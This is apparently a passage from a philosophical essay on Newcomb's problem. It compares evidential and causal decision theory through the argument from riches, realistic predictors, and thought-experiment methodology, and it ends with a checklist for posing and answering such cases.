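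Keeping the original ratio between the prizes would be harder. If the larger prize were $1,000, the smaller would be only $1, and paying everyone would still be expensive. Paying one participant in ten would reduce the cost, but in Brañas-Garza and colleagues' £5 dictator game, people with a one-in-ten chance of payment behaved much like those who weren't paid at all.

Before participants choose, the researchers could also ask some of them which option is best. If payment changed people's choices but not their judgments about which option is best, imagined choices would be poor predictions of what people do.

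## Using an imagined case to judge a decision theory

Suppose researchers ran that experiment and found that 60 of every 100 people would take both boxes, whether or not the money was real. Suppose also that 25 of those 60 think taking one box is best but doubt that they could leave the $1,000 behind, and that the 40 who would take one box all think it is best. Then 65 of the 100 share the verdict of evidential decision theory (EDT), although the finding that 60 would take both boxes might please a defender of causal decision theory (CDT).

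### What an answer is evidence of

A judgement about which option is rational conflicts directly with any theory that ranks the options the other way. It is stronger evidence against the theory if the person accepted everything the case stipulates and would judge another case with the same structure the same way. Even then, one judgement rarely refutes a theory, because rival theories may give worse results in other cases. *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* mentions a common view that one-boxing is easy to argue for in words, but that it is hard to find a theory that favours it without giving absurd results in other cases.

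If her answer is a forecast, it is evidence about a theory of how people behave. EDT and CDT are theories of how people ought to choose, so either could be correct even if people choose differently, just as arithmetic is correct even though people make mistakes in addition. A forecast could matter indirectly if people kept choosing against a theory after they had understood the case and still thought they were right, but then the evidence against the theory would be their judgement, not their behaviour.

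A third kind of evidence is how well people do when they choose a certain way. For example, one-boxers average $900,000. To use this against a theory, one has to assume that people who choose rationally do better, and check that the people being compared had the same chances.

### "One-boxing is right, but I would take both"

Marta's forecast of her own choice is no evidence against EDT, but it raises a doubt about whether she really believes that one-boxing is right. Lewis remarks that a person who is unsure what she will do must be unsure about her beliefs, her desires or the standards of rationality she will follow. Marta may be about to break her own standard because the cash tempts her, or to follow Paul's because his argument is the one that convinces her when she has to choose.

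One way to find out is to shrink the temptation. If the transparent box held $1 and visible cash was her only problem, she should find it easy to leave the dollar behind. If she would still take both, because "the million is either there or it isn't", she is reasoning like Paul. (Leaving the dollar would not prove the opposite. Someone who couldn't decide between the two theories might also give up $1 more readily than $1,000.)

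Another way is to let Marta choose away from the money. Wells imagines a player who writes her decision on a card for a proxy to carry out. Suppose Marta writes such a card at home, after the predictor has filled the boxes. If she writes "one box" and is relieved that she can't grab the cash, she holds the judgement and is weak-willed when the money is near. If she calmly writes "both", she probably doesn't hold it. The boxes must already be filled, because if the predictor were going to read the card before making its prediction, Paul would write "one box" too.

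Marta may also have meant something else by "right". Some people who say that one-boxing is right mean that it is best to be a one-boxer, which Paul accepts. Others are repeating what they learned about EDT in a course. If Marta finds each argument convincing while she is thinking about it, her answer is weak evidence for either theory.

### Why two-boxers aren't rich

One-boxers take their riches as a sign that they choose better. Lewis replies that the predictor reserved the riches for the irrational. He quotes Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who had argued that if a good predictor pays people for being irrational, "irrationality will be richly rewarded". Lewis prefers "pre-rewarded", since the choice doesn't cause the reward.

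Lewis wanted to know whether one-boxers have to accept this moral too. He tried to imagine a predictor who instead leaves the million only for people who will make whichever choice is *irrational according to EDT*. If that choice is taking one box, one-boxers will find the million, so taking one box is excellent news and EDT favours it after all. If that choice is taking both boxes, EDT favours taking both for the same reason. Either way the story contradicts itself, so followers of EDT can never know beforehand, as two-boxers do, that only the irrational choice will pay well.

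Lewis called the dispute a standoff because two-boxers can consistently say that the one-boxers' riches prove nothing, and one-boxers can consistently disagree. *Richness and rationality* also concludes that the argument from riches does not settle whether causal decision theory is adequate.

Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, calls the two-boxer's reply the "opportunity defence", because it says that two-boxers never had an opportunity to win the million. He compares it with Frankfurt cases, named after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in which a man makes a decision for his own reasons, but someone else would have made him decide the same way if he had wavered. Many philosophers say that the man had no opportunity to do otherwise. Ahmed argues that anyone who agrees can't use the opportunity defence. Paul could still use it if he held that the man did have another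 option.

### Which comparisons are fair

Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* presents the dispute as a conversation between Erica, who took one box, and Chloe, who took both. Chloe reminds Erica of an earlier game in which both boxes were transparent. Erica saw that her million was missing, while Fred saw his, took only the box containing it and left $1,000 behind. Erica agrees that Fred chose badly, yet he ended up richer than she did. She replies that comparing her with Fred is unfair because they had different evidence and so faced different choices, whereas she and Chloe faced the same one.

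Chloe thinks a fair comparison must also give both players the same boxes. With a predictor who is right 90% of the time, the averages over many games are:

| | Boxes filled for a one-boxer | Boxes filled for a two-boxer |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $900,000 | $100,000 |
| Take both boxes | $901,000 | $101,000 |

Erica compares the $900,000 with the $101,000. Chloe compares the figures within each column and finds that taking both boxes always earns $1,000 more. She eventually concludes that rational people are those who create the most wealth from what they have in front of them, even if others end up with more.

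Chloe's first attempt at a general rule implies that both choices are irrational in a case with two doors. A predictor who is right 80% of the time puts $100 behind the door it expects a player *not* to choose. Players who choose the black door average $20, when the white door would have earned them $80, and the reverse is true for players who choose the white door. She has to look for a better way to equalise the opportunities, as defenders of causal decision theory (CDT) do in Death in Damascus.

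Wells looks for a case where everyone has the same opportunities and followers of EDT do worse. A fair coin toss determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000, so the box is worth $1,000 on average. Marta can take it for free or pay $3,000 for it, which nobody would normally do.

There is also a light, which a predictor has set after foreseeing whether she will pay for the box. The light is on if the box holds the cheque and she will take it for free, and off if it holds the bill and she will pay. In the other two cases, the predictor tosses another coin to set the light. If the predictor is always right, EDT values Marta's options as follows once she has seen the light:

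| | Pay $3,000 for the box | Take it for free |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | +$3,000 | +$2,667 |
| Light off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

Paying looks better to Marta whether the light is on or off. With the light on, for example, a person who pays must have the cheque, while a person who takes the box for free has a one-in-three chance of the bill. Marta can foresee that she will waste $3,000 if she looks, so she would rather pay a $2,000 fee to choose without looking. She then takes the box for free and, after the fee, loses $1,000 on average. Paul looks at the light, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average.

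Marta can't complain that Paul got better boxes, since a coin toss settled what was in them. But *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* replies that Wells has not described a decision problem in which his claim is true. It identifies four problems he might have had in mind, and argues that followers of EDT do at least as well as followers of CDT in each. Wells accepts that Marta would do as well as Paul if she could give a proxy a card telling him to take the box for free whatever the light showed. He thinks it is enough for his argument that she does worse without the card, because Paul doesn't have one either. The two sides therefore disagree about which problem Marta faces, as well as what she should do.

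Neal has a simpler way to make opportunities equal. His predictor makes one forecast for a whole city and fills everyone's opaque box if most people there would take one box. Marta learns that 80% of people in the city would choose the same way, but not which way. If she thinks she is typical, EDT values taking one box at $800,000 and taking both at $201,000. Yet in either kind of city, each two-boxer leaves with exactly $1,000 more than each one-boxer. A one-boxer can correctly reply that people are much richer in cities where most take one box, but Marta's choice doesn't affect which kind of city she is in.

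### Can anyone imagine the case properly?

Some philosophers doubt that Newcomb's problem is a usable test of a decision theory. J. L. Mackie argued in 1977 that no conceivable situation fits everything a reader would naturally take the description to mean. José Luis Bermúdez saw little point in inventing ever stranger explanations of the predictor's powers. He challenged defenders of the problem to describe a complete case and explain how a rational person could arrive at the probabilities it requires.

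Slezak (2013), in *Realizing Newcomb's Problem*, discusses a late remark by Richard Jeffrey, who compared Newcomb problems to Escher's drawing of an endless staircase, where each step looks possible but the staircase could not exist. Slezak thinks the strange link between the choice and a box that is already full or empty is the whole point of the problem, so he distrusts attempts to replace it with realistic cases. According to Neal, Slezak suggests that a predictor could work by detecting a decision in the brain about 0.4 seconds before the person is aware of it. Neal objects that this would leave a player no time to think after the prediction.

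*Operationalizing Newcomb's Problem* tries to describe a version that a psychologist could run. You take a lie-detector test in which the psychologist asks whether you will sit in the waiting room for ten minutes afterwards. You say yes, and she gives you a sealed envelope. It holds $200 if you passed and $10 if you failed, and the test has been 90% accurate about who stays. On EDT you should stay unless ten minutes of your time is worth more than $152, while on CDT you should leave if you have anything better to do.

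Several readers changed the case as they answered it. One would stay because he keeps his word, a reason unrelated to the envelope. Another would toss a coin. A third asked why the test's record with other people, probably psychology students, should apply to him. If he thinks he is harder to predict than they are, EDT may not tell him to stay, and his answer can't be used to choose between the theories.

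### Neal's ordinary predictor

Neal accepts Bermúdez's challenge. The predictor only has to be slightly better than a coin toss, and it can do that with statistics about different kinds of people, without a simulation.

In one of his examples, 80% of people belong to a group in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% belong to a group in which 55% do. The groups could depend on things like education, height or brain size. If the predictor forecast the more common choice in each group, it would correctly predict 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. To be equally accurate for both, it instead predicts one-boxing for everyone in the small group and for a random 13.9% of the large one. It then correctly predicts 77% of each.

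For 1,000 players, Neal's figures imply these results:

| | Number of players | Share who find the million | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large group, one box | 40 | 13.9% | $139,000 |
| Large group, both boxes | 760 | 13.9% | $140,000 |
| Small group, one box | 110 | 100% | $1,000,000 |
| Small group, both boxes | 90 | 100% | $1,001,000 |
| *Everyone who takes one box* | 150 | 77% | $770,000 |
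| *Everyone who takes both boxes* | 850 | 23% | $231,000 |

One-boxers do far better on average, because most of them are in the group that gets the million. But within each group, taking both boxes earns $1,000 more.

If Marta knew her group and how the predictor treats it, she would learn nothing more about the box from her choice, and EDT would also favour taking both. Neal finds that one contestant knows too much in the game show that Viger and colleagues describe. The predictor asked her only whether she was a philosophy graduate student, and she knows that such students nearly always take both boxes, so she can work out that her box is empty.

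A player who knows only which group she belongs to can still face a real Newcomb problem. In another of Neal's examples, the predictor is right 70% of the time. Someone who knows she belongs to a group making up a tenth of the population, but not how its members choose, should think the prediction about her is about 62% likely to be right. That is still far above the 50.05% at which EDT begins to favour taking one box.

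### Is two-boxing plainly right here?

Neal thinks an imagined case can be used to judge a decision theory, and he starts with Susan, for whom smoking is only a sign of the condition that causes cancer. Nearly everyone thinks she should smoke, and defenders of EDT can agree by using the tickle defence. Neal therefore changes the story so that everyone wants to smoke and knows the same facts, and the condition works by inclining people towards a rule for choosing, such as CDT. People can't tell from a craving whether they have the condition, so deciding to smoke really is evidence of having it. Neal still thinks one should smoke, because the decision can't affect who has the condition.

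Neal then imagines playing Newcomb's problem in a town settled by Norwegians and Italians. The two groups go to different churches, read different books and eat different food. The predictor uses some of this information, or perhaps people's bowling scores, to predict their choices with 80% accuracy. A player doesn't know how her choice is connected to the contents of her box, but she would gain $1,000 by taking both boxes whichever explanation is true. Neal concludes that she should take both without knowing the explanation. There are far more possibilities to imagine here than the two in Susan's case, and he suspects that people lose track of them and start to reason as if their choice could affect the box.

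Neal also discusses how a one-boxer might reply. John Pollock had argued that if a gene explained people's choices, a player who learned from a test which variant she had should take both boxes, and should therefore take both even without the test. Ahmed answers that the test changes the problem, because her choice is a sign of what is in the box only before she learns the result. It can therefore be rational to take one box before the test and both after it. Assuming otherwise presupposes that EDT is wrong.

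Marta could give the same answer about the table. She would take both boxes if she knew which group she was in, whether large or small. But she doesn't know, and given what she knows, 77% is the right estimate of her chance of finding the million if she takes one box. Her position is consistent, so Neal hasn't refuted it, but he has made it less attractive by showing that she has to give up $1,000 for evidence about which group she belongs to.

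A one-boxer could also question how much the realistic version shows about people's intuitions. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60% of the time, although Neal thinks many people wouldn't. If a reader takes both boxes because a 77% predictor seems unimpressive, her answer doesn't support CDT, which recommends taking both however accurate the predictor is. Whoever poses the case should ask her whether the predictor's accuracy influenced her.

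Spencer, in *Arif Ahmed (ed.) Classical Philosophical Arguments*, suggests that realistic versions of Newcomb's problem might arise in monetary policy, elections and prisoner's dilemmas. Neal thinks that elections and prisoner's dilemmas are closer to his case of a city with a single forecast, and that causal decision theory gives the right answer in them too.

### Declining to imagine

Even a realistic case is different from a real choice. Nardo, in *What can thought-experiments do?*, compares Alice, who sees a child drowning and would ruin her expensive shoes by saving it, with Bob, who only imagines being in that situation. Alice has to either save the child or leave it, but Bob can also stop imagining, which he may prefer if both options are horrible. He might do this by disputing the assumptions of the case or asking what its words mean.

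Disputing a thought experiment's assumptions is sometimes reasonable, and readers should do so with Newcomb's problem if Mackie is right about it. Nardo's description suggests that we can tell an honest objection from an evasion by checking whether Bob raises the same doubts about cases that support his view. If Paul rejects Newcomb's problem because nobody could predict him so well, he should also reject a case with an equally good predictor that counts against EDT.

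The second difference is that Alice faces one particular situation, with one child and one pair of shoes, while Bob's description fits a huge number of possible situations. Nardo therefore thinks that Alice's decision strongly influences a few very similar situations, and that Bob's weakly influences many. This counts a correlation between choices as influence, which a follower of CDT would reject. But Bob's description does leave a lot open, so two readers who fill in different details may disagree even if they hold the same theory.

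Nardo's remedy is to make the case more specific, if possible by finding a real choice in one's own life with the same form. Bob could ask whether he should give up the price of a pair of shoes to save an actual child. A real choice with the form of Newcomb's problem is harder to find, but Marta could at least imagine a predictor that used her own school records.

### Two professors who both seem irrational

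Elga's (2020) short play *Newcomb University* makes both responses to the same kind of problem look absurd. A possible donor visits two professors. One of them, Professor Causey, keeps putting his finger into electrical outlets that predict whether the person approaching will touch them. If an outlet predicts a touch, it shocks him if he touches it and gives him a slightly worse shock from a distance if he doesn't. If it predicts no touch, it plays a pleasant tune if he touches it and does nothing otherwise. Touching is better whichever prediction was made, so Causey touches every outlet and gets a shock every time, while people who leave the outlets alone never get one.

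Professor Evidentia wants to give the donor an electric shock for the donor's own good. Last week, a device predicted whether she would do this. If it predicted that she wouldn't, it gave the donor 20 shocks at the time. Evidentia doesn't know what happened. She reasons that if she refrains, the donor has almost certainly had 20 shocks, but if she goes ahead, the donor will have only one in total. The donor remembers what happened, but when she tries to say, Evidentia covers her ears, because knowing would make the shock pointless.

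| | Newcomb's problem | Causey | Evidentia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better whatever the prediction was | Take both boxes | Touch the outlet | Don't shock the donor |
| Better as news | Take one box | Leave the outlet alone | Shock the donor |

The donor thinks both professors are mad, and many readers will sympathise. CDT supports Causey and EDT supports Evidentia, so anyone who condemns both needs a theory that treats the two cases differently. Elga doesn't recommend looking for one, because he thinks the details of at least one case mislead people. For example, they may not fully believe what the professors tell them and may suspect that Causey's outlets are ordinary. If the professors took that suspicion seriously enough, both would be acting irrationally under either theory.

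Elga concludes that defenders of a theory should explain why the opposite answer is tempting, as well as give an attractive argument for the theory's own answer. Schmidtz and Wright offer such an explanation for one-boxing. It resembles Ninan's point about people who suspect that their choice influences the prediction, and they add that making the opaque box transparent would remove the suspicion. Their explanation may be true of many one-boxers, but it doesn't apply to Marta, who is certain that she can't influence the box.

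Readers can check their own judgements by changing the details of a case. In *Newcomb's Problem*, edited by Arif Ahmed, Gallow retells the problem with an evil genius who has given you a sealed envelope. You can choose to pay her £1,000, though you want her to have as little money as possible. If she predicted years ago that you would pay, the envelope contains a cheque for £1,000,000. Someone who would leave $1,000 in a box in the original problem but wouldn't pay the evil genius £1,000 is probably refusing because she is a villain.

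### A checklist

For someone writing a case:

1. Ask either "Which option is rational?" or "What would you do?", and say whether the prediction has already happened.
2. Explain how the predictor works, how accurate it is about each choice, and why its record applies to the reader.
3. Take out other motives, such as honesty or friendship, unless they are part of the test.

For someone answering one:

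1. Say whether the answer is a judgement or a forecast. If they differ, give both.
2. Before rejecting the case as unrealistic, consider whether you would accept an equally strange one that supported your view.
3. Try the same structure with different details, and see whether your judgement changes.
4. If you argue from who ends up richer, say which people you are comparing and whether they had the same boxes in front of them.
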